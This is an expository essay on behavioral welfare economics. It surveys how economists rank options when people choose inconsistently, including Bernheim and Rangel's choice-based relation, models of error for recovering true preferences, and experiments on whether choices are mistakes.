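Sugden objected to dividing the man with the lottery ticket into two selves. Economists who divide people this way sometimes call a change an improvement if every self prefers it, which applies the Pareto criterion within a single person. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* can give the same ranking without dividing the person into selves.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that every menu can occur under every ancillary condition, and that under any given condition the person chooses as if she were maximizing a single utility function. Then x P* y exactly when x has higher utility than y under every ancillary condition. If x always has higher utility, she never chooses y when x is available. Conversely, if she never chooses y when x is available, she doesn't choose it from the menu containing only x and y under any condition, so x must have higher utility under all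 of them. The economist can therefore treat the ancillary conditions as selves without supposing that anyone's mind contains several decision makers.

These conditions fit what Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) called coherent arbitrariness. A number that comes to someone's attention, known as an anchor, affects how much she wants a good, but her choices are consistent for any given anchor. Suppose a man has £20 to spend on juice, at £2 a liter, and other things. He chooses as if he were maximizing

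y + d ln(z)

where z is the number of liters he buys, y is the money he keeps for other things, and d varies from 4 to 6 with the anchor. He buys 2 liters when d is 4 and 3 liters when d is 6. Any quantity between 2 and 3 liters is then a welfare optimum, meaning that P* places nothing he could afford above it, because there is some anchor at which he would choose exactly that quantity. One liter is not an optimum, because he would choose 2 liters over 1 under every anchor, and for similar reasons 4 liters is not one either. Ariely and his colleagues saw such behavior as an indictment of revealed preference. For Bernheim and Rangel, it replaces a single best quantity with a range, and the range narrows as the anchor has less effect.

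Saving is a harder case. In a common model of present bias, a person deciding at time t values her consumption c from then on at

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

where β and δ lie between 0 and 1. The factor δ discounts each further period by the same proportion, while β takes an extra cut from everything that is not immediate. Since β applies afresh in each period, she may intend to start saving tomorrow and then change her mind when tomorrow comes. The ancillary condition here is the sequence of decisions she faces, including any chance to commit herself in advance.

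Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Plan A gives her 100 units of utility in period 3, and plan B gives her 70 in period 1. In period 1, plan A is worth 80 to her, so she picks it if she can commit herself. Now suppose she can't, and turning down plan B would let her take 81 units in period 2 instead of waiting for the 100. In period 2, she would take the 81, because waiting would be worth only 80 to her. She foresees this in period 1, when the 81 units are worth 64.8 to her, so she takes plan B. She has now chosen each plan when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other.

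Bernheim and Rangel prove a general rule for people who foresee their own behavior in this way, provided that every choice is welfare-relevant. One plan stands above another if and only if its value, discounted by βδ for every period of delay, exceeds the value the person places on the other plan in period 1. Discounted this way, plan A is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, so it stands above any immediate reward worth less than 64. Any immediate reward worth more than 80 stands above plan A. Between 64 and 80, the comparison is ambiguous.

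The ambiguity grows quickly with delay. If each period is a day and β is 0.95, P* ranks a reward of 100 units in 30 days above immediate rewards worth less than about 21 and below those worth more than 95. For a reward a year away, the lower figure is practically zero. Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may therefore be informative about short-term procrastination but not about retirement, where economists most often want to apply the model.

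Bernheim and Rangel consider leaving out decisions that a person makes in stages and keeping only those that settle her whole plan at once. For an ordinary budget, the best plan is then the one she would choose in the first period, because her later choices can't rank plans that differ in what she has already consumed. If the first period is short, this comes close to ignoring β and discounting only by δ, as many economists recommend. The argument for leaving out staged decisions is that a single decision expresses one coherent point of view. But they admit that all behavior is coherent if we look at a small enough part of it, and they have no general rule for deciding when a part is too small.

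### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein independently developed a similar framework in *(A, f)* (2008). They pair a set of options A with a frame f, observable information that affects choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot and a picture of a casino table on the front page of a vacation catalogue.

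Salant and Rubinstein place x above y if the person chooses x from the menu {x, y} in every frame. This relation ranks more pairs than P* because it ignores larger menus, but it can contain a cycle, as it does for the diner's choices from the three pairs in Example 1. They therefore add conditions that relate choices from different menus. They mainly want to describe behavior, and they doubt that such a relation measures well-being because they consider choice and well-being independent concepts.

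In one of their models, a man can consider only a limited number of options, and he takes the best of those he considers. Suppose he prefers z to y but notices y first. He takes y when he has time to consider only one option and z when he has time to consider both. P* therefore leaves y and z unranked, although he prefers z. If we knew that he took y only when he had not considered z, we would ignore those choices, but we cannot tell from his choices alone how many options he considered.

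### Narrowing the domain

When P* ranks too few pairs of options, an economist can remove choice situations from the welfare-relevant domain. This never removes a ranking from P* and may add some. Bernheim and Rangel expect some narrowing to be necessary, because choices across every conceivable situation might conflict so often that they would be nearly useless as a guide. The economist then needs a reason for removing some situations and keeping others.

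She might ask the man who takes y on Thursday and x on Friday which of these choices should count. He has to answer on Thursday or earlier, when he is still at a distance from the reward, as he is when he takes y. His answer therefore cannot settle whether people judge better at a distance or in the moment. It is also another choice, and he might reverse it if she asked him to choose again at the next level up.

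Bernheim and Rangel therefore look for evidence that a person misperceived her options. In one example, a man chooses x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we have good reason to follow the first choice. They also mention American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but look only to the left before stepping into the road. We would not infer from this that they want to be hit by a vehicle.

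Bernheim and Rangel call this a mild change to their approach, because they use the evidence only to decide which choices to set aside and still rank options by the remaining choices. That description may understate the change, because if a person has made two conflicting choices between x and y, removing one of them decides which option is better for her. The claim that P* never overrules choice applies only to choices the economist has decided to keep.

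### Mistakes as misunderstandings

By 2016, Bernheim had changed some of his earlier views and gave the framework a different foundation. He argued that we should defer to people's choices because each person is the best judge of her own well-being when she understands what her options will lead to. This also gave him a principle for narrowing the domain, since this reason for deference does not apply to choices that rest on a misunderstanding.

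Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim objects that this can be circular, because they also infer true preferences from the choices that they do not consider mistakes. His own definition has two conditions and does not mention true preferences:

1. The person's understanding of her options and their outcomes is inconsistent with the information available to her.
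2. Another available option is one that she would choose over the one she took if she were not under that misunderstanding.

In his example, Norma looks into two boxes and sees apples in the red one and pears in the yellow one. Later she misremembers and picks the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. This meets the first condition, but she may prefer pears to apples and so have chosen correctly by luck. If she would take the red box after looking inside both again, the second condition also holds, and her original choice was a mistake.

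An economist can test for the misunderstanding by asking Norma, before she chooses, what she thinks is in the boxes. If she later says that she had forgotten about the pears, we have evidence of a mistake. Saying that she wishes she had taken the apples is not enough, because she may have changed her mind. Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi have applied the idea in experiments on investment decisions.

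Bernheim also uses the definition to evaluate nudges, changes in how options are presented that steer people without restricting them. He imagines a man called Norman who knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 percent of his income without teaching him anything. After a session with a neutral adviser, Norman understands the consequences of saving and chooses 8 percent. If he then had to choose between saving nothing and saving 10 percent, he would choose 10. The advertisements therefore make him better off by the standard of his own informed choice, although the adviser would be better still. Bernheim considers only what Norman chooses once he understands his options, whereas Thaler and Sunstein would ask what he would do with complete information and unlimited willpower.

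This standard is easier to apply, but it leaves more conflicts unresolved. If Joe notices the dish at the back, he understands his options under both displays, so both of his choices stay in the domain and P* still cannot rank the dishes.

Bernheim thinks economists should admit such ambiguity rather than hide it behind a strong assumption about what people really want. He also argues that the ambiguity may matter less than it seems to, and cites his study of 401(k) defaults with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov. Employees behaved as if changing their contribution were extremely costly, but most theories of why defaults matter imply that the cost would appear very small in other contexts. Depending on which contexts they count, economists could include this cost in full or discount it heavily. The choice made surprisingly little difference to the study's results on the best default, because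 only employees who leave the default bear the cost, and it appeared much lower for them than for those who stayed.

That result is encouraging, but it depends on who leaves the default, and nothing similar helps with Joe. Bernheim attributes imprecise conclusions about welfare to the limits of our knowledge, and he recommends looking for more evidence about which choices to exclude. This makes sense for the pedestrian and for Norma. However, he also thinks that people probably have no complete set of preferences to discover. In his view, they weigh the aspects of an experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may change with the context. If Joe chooses this way, there may be nothing more to learn about whether cake or fruit is better for him. An economist who wants a definite answer has to assume that Joe has a preference between them that does not depend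 on the display.

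## Formal methods for recovering true preferences, 2008–2026

If Joe has a preference between cake and fruit that does not depend on the display, his choices are distorted evidence of it. Several economists have tried to recover such preferences by assuming a model of how errors arise, then looking for the preference that would have produced the observed choices given those errors. The model may be a detailed account of how someone searches through her options, or only the assumption that she chooses correctly more often than not.

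### Why choices are not enough

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and choose what she prefers, or prefer coffee and always choose what she likes less. Both explanations fit her choices, and seeing her choose tea more times would not rule out either. The second is absurd, but we reject it because of what we believe about how people decide, not because of anything in her choices.

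In 2008, Bernheim stated the problem of inferring preferences from choices in general terms. Every explanation of behavior combines a preference with a process that turns it into choices, and choice data can only test the two together. To learn the preference, an economist has to rule out some processes on other grounds. Economists call this an identification problem because different explanations imply the same data. Machine learning researchers later encountered the same problem.

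The problem arises even without mistakes if a person's well-being depends on the situation in which she chooses as well as on what she gets. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin asked in 2008 whether choices could still tell us enough to judge welfare in that case. Bernheim developed their argument with a formula for well-being:

u = f(x) – α[highest g on the menu – g(x)]

Here f(x) could be how much a diner enjoys dish x, and g(x) how healthy it is. The part in brackets is the guilt he feels when he passes over a healthier dish, and α is the weight of that guilt. If α is very large, he always takes the healthiest dish available. His choices are consistent and reveal how he ranks dishes by health. But because he never passes over a healthier dish, he feels no guilt, and his well-being is f(x), which has no influence on what he takes. If the cafeteria stopped serving fruit, he would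 eat cake without guilt, and we could not tell from his choices whether he was better or worse off. Letting him choose between a menu with fruit and one without would not help, because he would feel guilty about turning down the fruit.

A shortage of data is a milder problem than inconsistent choices. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) study what economists can infer from a limited number of purchases that are consistent and free of mistakes. Suppose a shopper buys basket x on one occasion and basket y on another, and could have afforded basket z both times. If she likes having more of each good and doesn't mind mixtures, a basket of half of x and half of y is at least as good for her as z, even if nobody has seen her buy it. Chambers and Echenique give an exact rule for identifying all the comparisons that follow from this kind of reasoning.

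The resulting ranking usually leaves many pairs of baskets unranked. When a policy affects many people, economists can use the ranking to show that the policy is inefficient whatever preferences explain the past purchases. If they cannot show this, they can conclude only that the policy might be efficient. Observing more purchases, at sufficiently varied prices, would narrow the uncertainty but would not rule out the possibility that the shopper chooses badly.

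### Working back from a theory of error

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that each person has an underlying ordering that reflects her welfare, and that irrelevant details distort it in her choices. They model this with a distortion function, which lists, for each possible true ordering, all the orderings she might display in different circumstances. The economist observes some displayed orderings and keeps every possible true ordering whose list includes all of them. If none remains, the economist rejects the assumed distortion function. If exactly one remains, it is the person's true ordering, provided the function is correct.

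In their first example, a woman always considers her options in alphabetical order. On Mondays she takes c whenever it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays she takes a whenever it is available, and otherwise c. She never takes b when either of the others is available, so P* places both a and c above b. It leaves a and c unranked.

Suppose she is satisficing, a procedure that Herbert Simon described in 1955. She goes through the options in order and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, she goes back and takes the best. Her standard for "good enough" may change from day to day. The economist can then reason as follows:

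1. On Monday she passes over a and takes c, so a was not good enough that day. Either c was good enough, or neither was and c was the best available. In both cases c is better than a.
2. When only a and b are available on Monday, she takes a. Since a was not good enough, she would have taken b if b had been. Neither was, so she took the better of the two, and a is better than b.
3. On Friday she takes a when c is also available. She may have lowered her standard and stopped before she reached c, so this choice does not show that a is better.

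The only ordering that fits is c, then a, then b. The theory also rules out some behavior, so her choices can count against it. In another version of satisficing, a person who finds nothing good enough takes the last option she looked at. Under that version, she would choose b over a on Monday, but she chooses a, so an economist can reject that version.

Rubinstein and Salant offer a different theory for people who report their preferences with small errors. They imagine a voter who once ranks the parties Left, Center, Right, and another time ranks them Center, Right, Left. If each report can switch at most one pair of parties that are next to each other in her true ordering, that ordering must be Center, Left, Right, which she never reported. Switching the first two parties gives her first report, and switching the last two gives her second.

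These theories add rankings where P* has none, but a theory of error can also reverse P*. In another example, a person ranks four options in the order c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. The economist assumes that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options that are far apart in her true ordering, she also reverses everything between them. Only two true orderings then fit both reports: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both place a above b, even though both reports, and therefore P*, place b above a. If her true ordering is c, a, b, d, she made the small mistake of swapping a and b in her first report and reversed the whole ordering in her second.

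An economist who accepted this theory would give *a* to someone who has always ranked *b* above *a* when asked. Rubinstein and Salant regard this as a legitimate consequence of their approach. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that anyone errs in this way. An economist would need strong evidence for the theory before acting on it.

Joe's case is closer to their example of a shop that highlights some products, perhaps by placing them near the cashier. They assume that highlighting can raise a product in the customer's ranking but never lower it. So a customer who passes over one product to take another that isn't highlighted must truly prefer the one they take. Under this theory, Joe would reveal his preference if he ever reached past the more prominent dish to take the other. He never does, so he could truly prefer either the cake or the fruit.

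### Learning from people who ignore the frame

Other customers may well choose a less prominent dish. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck published a method in 2020 that starts from such people. In its simplest form, it compares two similar groups choosing between the same two options, where the frame favors one option for the first group and the other for the second. It assumes that nobody chooses an option because the frame favors the other one, and that anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.

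In Madrian and Shea's study of retirement savings, automatic enrollment raised participation from 49 to 86 percent. If the employees with and without automatic enrollment were otherwise alike, the method divides them into three types.

| Type of employee | Share | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Joins under either rule | 49% | They joined although the default was to stay out |
| Stays out under either rule | 14% | They opted out although the default was to join |
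| Follows the default | 37% | The remainder |

The first two types together make up 63 percent of employees. Of these, 78 percent (49 out of 63) prefer to join. Calculating this share requires both participation rates.

The method doesn't show what the other 37 percent prefer, so the share of the whole staff who want to be in the plan could be anywhere from 49 to 86 percent. It is 78 percent if the 37 percent have the same preferences as their colleagues, but they may not. People with a strong preference have more reason to fill in a form, so those who follow the default may care less about the plan or know less about it. Goldin and Reck therefore hold that economists have to investigate how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. There is no such relationship to find if the employees who follow the default have no preference apart from it.

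A person can also make the same choice under both frames and still be mistaken. An employee who wrongly believes that she would lose her contributions if she changed jobs might stay out under either rule. The method would count her as preferring to stay out, while Bernheim's later test for misunderstandings would exclude her choice.

### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking that comes closest to a person's choices as a whole, without considering which frame she faced. Suppose she makes 30 choices between pairs of options. She chooses a over b 7 times out of 10, b over c 8 times out of 10, and a over c 6 times out of 10. P* ranks no pair here, because she chose both options in every pair at least once.

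For each choice, a ranking requires one swap for every available option it places above the one the person chose. When every menu has two options, the total is the number of choices that contradict the ranking. Suppose the ranking is a first, b second and c third. If the person chose b over a 3 times, c over b 2 times and c over a 4 times, the ranking requires 9 swaps.

| Ranking, best first | Swaps from {a, b} | Swaps from {b, c} | Swaps from {a, c} | Total |
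|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| b, a, c | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| a, c, b | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| b, c, a | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |

The ranking with the fewest swaps is a, b, c, and Apesteguia and Ballester call it the swaps preference. In general, the swaps index is

I = the minimum, over all rankings P, of Σ f(A, x) · n(P, A, x)

where f(A, x) is the share of all observations in which the person faces menu A and takes x, and n(P, A, x) is the number of options in A that P places above x. In the example it is 9/30, or 0.3. The index indicates how far to trust the ranking. A low value supports it, while Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that a high value calls for caution or for a specific model of how the person decides.

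The index counts swaps because, on larger menus, some inconsistent choices are worse than others. Choosing the worst of five options needs four swaps, while choosing the second best needs one. Apesteguia and Ballester apply the index to an experiment by William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry, in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. One participant's choices became consistent after removing two of them, but those two needed five swaps. Another participant made three inconsistent choices that needed one swap each. The second participant is less rational by an older measure, which counts the choices an economist would have to remove, but the first is less rational by the swaps index because he or she passed over more of the better options.

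The swaps preference can also contradict P*. Suppose someone takes x over y 45 times and y over z 45 times. Five times she takes z over x, and five times she takes y from a menu of all three. The ranking x, y, z needs only 10 swaps, and every other ranking needs at least 45. But she has never taken x when z was available, so P* places z above x. P* compares x and z using only the menus that contain both, whereas the swaps preference also counts the 90 choices of x over y and y over z.

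Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps preference is the person's true ranking under one main condition. Whenever x is truly better than y, she must choose x at least as often as y across all menus that contain both, and strictly more often if she ever chooses between just those two. If the data include every menu, no other ranking fits her choices as well.

Any ranking other than the true one has two neighboring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only for choices in which she took one of the two from a menu that contained both. Since she takes the better one at least as often as the worse one, the exchange cannot increase the total. Repeating this step eventually produces the true ranking, so no ranking can need fewer swaps than the true one.

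The condition holds in several common models of error. In one, the person adds a random amount to the value of each option before comparing them. In another, she occasionally chooses something other than the best option by mistake. The condition can fail if she does not notice every option, because she may rarely choose a good option that she rarely notices. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that economists could handle such cases by giving some swaps more weight than others, but the weights would have to come from information other than the choices.

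If the director puts the cake in front on 20 days out of 30, Joe takes cake 20 times and fruit 10 times, so the swaps preference ranks cake above fruit. If she had put the fruit in front on 20 days, it would rank fruit above cake. The ranking therefore reflects how often she used each display. The swaps index requires no explicit theory of frames, but it assumes that errors do not systematically favor the worse option.

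### Rival explanations of the same choices

In 2014, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti argued that economists need a model of how people decide in order to judge welfare from inconsistent choices. Rubinstein and Salant's work supports this view, because P* tends to rank fewer pairs as conflicting choices accumulate, while a theory of error can make those conflicts informative. For example, economists can infer the voter's whole ordering from her two reports only because the reports differ.

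Manzini and Mariotti had already proposed such a model in 2008, in which a person first rules out whole categories of options and then chooses the option she prefers from the rest. The model excludes some patterns of choice, so economists can test it, and if it passes they can use the preference it contains to judge welfare. Bernheim replied the same year that other models may pass the same test, so passing does not show that the model is right. In one rival model, a person considers only options that she can justify by some rationale, and chooses the one she prefers among them. A simple version of Manzini and Mariotti's model fits exactly the same choices as this rival. An economist could also relabel the rationales as the person's real preferences, and would then reach different conclusions about her welfare.

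Bernheim's best example is the model of present bias from the previous section. As before, plan A gives 100 units of utility in period 3 and plan B gives 70 in period 1. If β is 0.8 and δ is ignored, the chooser acts in period 1 as if plan A were worth 80.

The usual explanation is that she really cares about all periods equally, but an irrational attraction to immediate rewards makes her undervalue later ones. Another is that she really discounts each further period by a factor of 0.8, but an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes her overvalue rewards more than one period away. We could call this future bias.

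| Explanation | True value of plan A | True value of plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 100 | 70 | A |
| Future bias | 64 | 70 | B |

Both explanations predict the same choice in every possible situation, so observing more of her choices could not show which is correct. But they support opposite policies. In period 1 she would accept a binding commitment to plan A, which would protect her from a mistake if she has a present bias but lock her into one if she has a future bias.

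Economists who attribute her behavior to present bias, the usual explanation, must also overrule some choices that never conflict. For example, she would choose 90 units in period 1 over plan A whenever she was offered both, so P* ranks the 90 units above plan A. These economists must conclude that this choice is always a mistake.

Brain scans show what happens when a person decides, but not which part of it is her preference and which part is error. Samuel McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions of the brain. Bernheim points out that activity in the first region could reflect a bias toward the present, but activity in the second could equally reflect a bias toward the future. Both could also be part of how she ordinarily works out what a reward is worth.

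Economists can also explain inconsistent choices by dividing a person into several selves, one for each period, with no self in error. They then have to combine the selves' preferences. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) proposes a rule that scales each self's utility from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, then adds the results. Unlike requiring every self to agree, this rule always produces a complete ranking.

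It also requires information that choices cannot provide. To compare two whole plans, the economist needs to know how each self feels about her past consumption, and nobody can choose her own past. Peitler and Schlag assume as a benchmark that later selves do not care about past consumption, but leave open whether this is plausible.

That assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum between two periods, the utility of consuming an amount c is √c, and β is again 0.8. In period 1 she would keep 39 percent for period 2, and her choices would be the same whether or not her second self cares about past consumption. If her second self does not care about it, Peitler and Schlag's rule recommends keeping 81 percent, since that self benefits only from what is left. If her second self values past consumption as much as current consumption, the rule recommends 44 percent.

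An economist could avoid picking one explanation by admitting all the plausible ones and accepting only the conclusions they share. Rubinstein and Salant's approach allows an economist with several theories of error to keep every ordering that fits at least one theory the data have not refuted. But the more theories she admits, the less she can conclude. Bernheim cites a framework by Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman in which a voting rule combines any number of a person's conflicting motives into a choice. If the person always chooses x over y, it follows only that most of her motives favor x. The other motives might matter more for her well-being, so even consistent choices would not prove that x is better for her.

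A theory of error is therefore usable only if evidence other than choices gives us reason to prefer it to its rivals. If we think that the woman who takes *a* on Fridays is satisficing, we can watch whether she looks at *c* before she decides. Observation could also show whether an employee knew that the savings plan existed. It is much harder to think of an observation that would show whether a person is too impatient today or too anxious about next year.

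## Experiments on which choices are mistakes, 2015–2026

An economist can test whether someone has made a mistake by giving her more information, or pointing out an inconsistency, and seeing whether she changes her choice. This lets her decide for herself which choice was wrong. The economist still has to assume that her later choice is the better guide, and some experiments support that assumption better than others.

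### Choosing with more information

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied how Americans chose between incandescent light bulbs and compact fluorescent ones (CFLs). A CFL used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long, which saved its owner around $5 a year. Yet in 2010, only 28 percent of the household sockets that could hold a CFL had one. Many people disliked CFLs, but others may not have known or thought about the savings. The United States and many other countries had passed laws against incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that buyers overlooked the bulbs' running costs.

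Allcott and Taubinsky ran one experiment on a nationally representative online platform and another in stores. J-PAL's research summary, *The Lightbulb Paradox*, reports a sample of 2,620 survey participants. Online, people made choices with real stakes between a compact fluorescent lightbulb (CFL) and an incandescent bulb at a series of prices. The price difference at which someone switched bulbs showed how much more they would pay for the CFL. A randomly selected group then received information about energy costs, and participants chose again at a list of prices.

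The information raised the amount people would pay for a CFL by $2.30 on average and the CFL's market share at normal prices by about 12 percentage points. Allcott and Taubinsky treat the change in what a person would pay as the size of her original mistake. This is close to Bernheim's definition of a mistake as a choice that someone would change if she understood her options.

A subsidy mainly affects people who are nearly indifferent between a CFL and an incandescent bulb, so its ideal size depends on how much those people undervalue the CFL. Allcott and Taubinsky estimated the ideal subsidy at about $3, slightly more than electric utilities typically offered. But they found that ignorance and inattention alone did not justify banning incandescent bulbs. Suppose Ann would need a $1 discount from the normal price to choose a CFL before learning about energy costs, but would pay $1 above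 the normal price afterward. Ben would need a $6 discount before and a $4 discount afterward. A $3 subsidy would lead Ann to buy the bulb she would choose if informed, and would not change what Ben buys. A ban would also benefit Ann by $1, but it would cost Ben $4. Many people in the experiment were like Ben and still wanted incandescent bulbs after receiving the information.

These results depend on the assumption that the information told people everything they were missing about energy costs, made them pay full attention to those costs and had no other effect. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. If the information made some people think too much about electricity, it added a new mistake to their later choices.

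The store experiment gives another reason for caution. At a large home improvement retailer, similar information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs shoppers bought, and it probably did not raise the CFL's market share by more than about 5 percentage points. Shoppers who were not given the information may already have seen much of it in the store. The store may also have been too distracting for those who were given it to become fully informed.

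Even online, people who had received the information valued a CFL at only about $5 more than an incandescent bulb, although it would save them about $40 over its lifetime. Allcott and Taubinsky's method counts the difference as preference. Some of it surely is, since many people disliked the bulbs, but some may be excessive impatience, which information about electricity would not correct.

### The same payment described in two ways

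Information also does little for people who can't work out what it implies. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2022) measured this kind of error by describing the same financial option in a simple way and in a complex way. For example, a woman might be offered $20.47 in 72 days, or $10 invested for 72 days at 1 percent a day, compounded daily, which also comes to $20.47. If she would give up $15 today when she sees the total, but only $11 when she has to calculate it, her misunderstanding of compound interest leads her to undervalue the investment by $4.

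Impatience should reduce the value of both offers equally, and only the difference between the two values counts as an error, so the economist does not have to decide whether the woman is too impatient. Ambuehl and colleagues argue that the size of this difference measures a loss of welfare even if people have other biases.

They used the method to compare two financial education courses, only one of which included practice and feedback. The courses seemed equally beneficial when judged by financial literacy and by the direction in which people's choices moved. But only the course with practice and feedback made people's errors less severe on average.

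The usual measures can mislead. Suppose Ann undervalues investments by $4, while Ben values them correctly. After a course that praises compound interest, both value investments $4 more highly. Ann now values them correctly, but Ben overvalues them by $4. The average error is still $2, although an economist who knew only that people tend to undervalue investments would think the course had helped.

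The experiment could identify errors because there was good reason to trust one description over the other. People who see the total instead of the interest rate lose no relevant information. The disease problem gives no such reason to trust one wording over the other, since both are equally easy to understand.

### Breaking one's own rules

In both experiments, the economists decided in advance which conditions produce the better choice. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck left more of the judgment to their subjects. They asked 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices had broken those rules.

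The experiment had three stages:

1. Subjects read a series of rules, illustrated with colored circles that stood for lotteries. For each rule, they could either let it make a decision for them or make that decision themselves. Someone who adopted transitivity, for example, and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A rather than C.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the questions from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
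3. They saw each rule they had adopted next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine what a subject earned. Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each rule to check whether people would adopt any rule an experimenter showed them. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A.

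About 85 percent of subjects adopted each of the real rules, compared with about 10 percent for the reversed ones. But adopting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had not broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 468 cases, people broke a real rule they had adopted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of these cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent. In the remaining 3 percent, they either dropped the rule and also changed their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule.

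| Rule | Cases | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: always choose the same way between the same two lotteries | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, changing that part in both should not change your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
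| Independence: if you choose A over B, choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose a lottery that gives a better chance of exceeding any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People changed their choices in about three quarters of cases for the top three rules in the table, but in only about a third for the bottom three, which involve combining lotteries or comparing all their probabilities. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against comparing the rules too closely, because the number of questions differed between rules and some violations may be more serious than others. They also cannot tell whether people who kept their choices disagreed with what the rule implied or did not understand it.

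The results for dominance suggest that misunderstanding was at least part of the reason subjects left conflicts unresolved. Ninety percent of subjects adopted this rule, more than any other. Yet those who broke it left the conflict unresolved in about half of cases, keeping a lottery that gave them worse chances of winning money, which few of them are likely to have wanted.

Some subjects may also have grown tired of revising. Subjects left 31 percent of conflicts unchanged the first time they could revise a violation of a given rule and 40 percent the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to make a decision themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. More of them adopted rules, so they had more conflicts to review, and the proportion they left unchanged rose from 33 to 65 percent. Keeping a choice is therefore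 weak evidence that someone endorses it.

### Can we trust the revised choice?

People may revise a choice because they think they are supposed to, so a revision is not conclusive evidence that the original choice was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised choices better express what people want, because people know more about what the rule implies by the time they revise. The economist João Ferreira similarly gives special weight to choices that people confirm.

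The reversed rules help to test this. When people broke a reversed rule that they had adopted, they dropped the rule in 35 percent of 124 cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20 percent. They were much less willing to change their choices to fit a bad rule than a good one, though some did.

The difference disappeared in a follow-up with 500 people recruited online, which tested only the independence rule and its reverse. Three quarters adopted the real rule and one quarter adopted the reversed one, so people could still partly tell them apart. But those who broke a rule they had adopted changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases, whether the rule was real or reversed. The share who dropped the rule was also similar, at 24 percent for the real one and 22 percent for the reverse. These revisions therefore give little reason to think that people had broken the independence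 rule by mistake.

Participants also took a test of whether they stop to check answers that seem right but are wrong. Among those with below-average scores, 36 percent changed their choices to fit the independence rule and 17 percent dropped it. Among those with above-average scores, 27 percent changed their choices and 30 percent dropped the rule. If revising toward the rule reflected careful thought, we would expect high scorers to change their choices more often and drop the rule less often than low scorers. People who changed their choices started responding after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a quick response could be a sign of a strong preference, but do not regard the evidence as conclusive.

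Earlier results also varied. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that when Paul Slovic and Tversky explained violations to their subjects in 1974, few changed their choices. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against particular decisions without first asking them whether they wanted to follow a general rule. Someone who has just adopted a rule may feel more pressure to obey it.

### Inconsistencies that people might defend

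According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to find out whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. One reason to break a rule on purpose is to avoid regret. Suppose a die roll determines what each of three lotteries pays.

| Lottery | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
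| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each lottery gives an equal chance of $10, $20 or $30. If a woman cares only about her chances of winning each amount, she will be indifferent between them. But if she chooses B over A and rolls a 5, she will know that she could have had $20 more. If she chooses A, she can miss out on at most $10. If she mainly wants to avoid large regrets, she will choose A over B. For the same reason, she will choose B over C and C over A.

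Her choices are circular, but she might stand by them after seeing the circle, since each one avoids the regret she cares about. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment did not test this possibility well because it described lotteries only by their prizes and probabilities, so subjects could not see what they would have won from the other lottery on the same roll. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* adapts the experiment to test whether people are more or less likely to regard their choices as mistakes when the connection between the prizes is easier to see.

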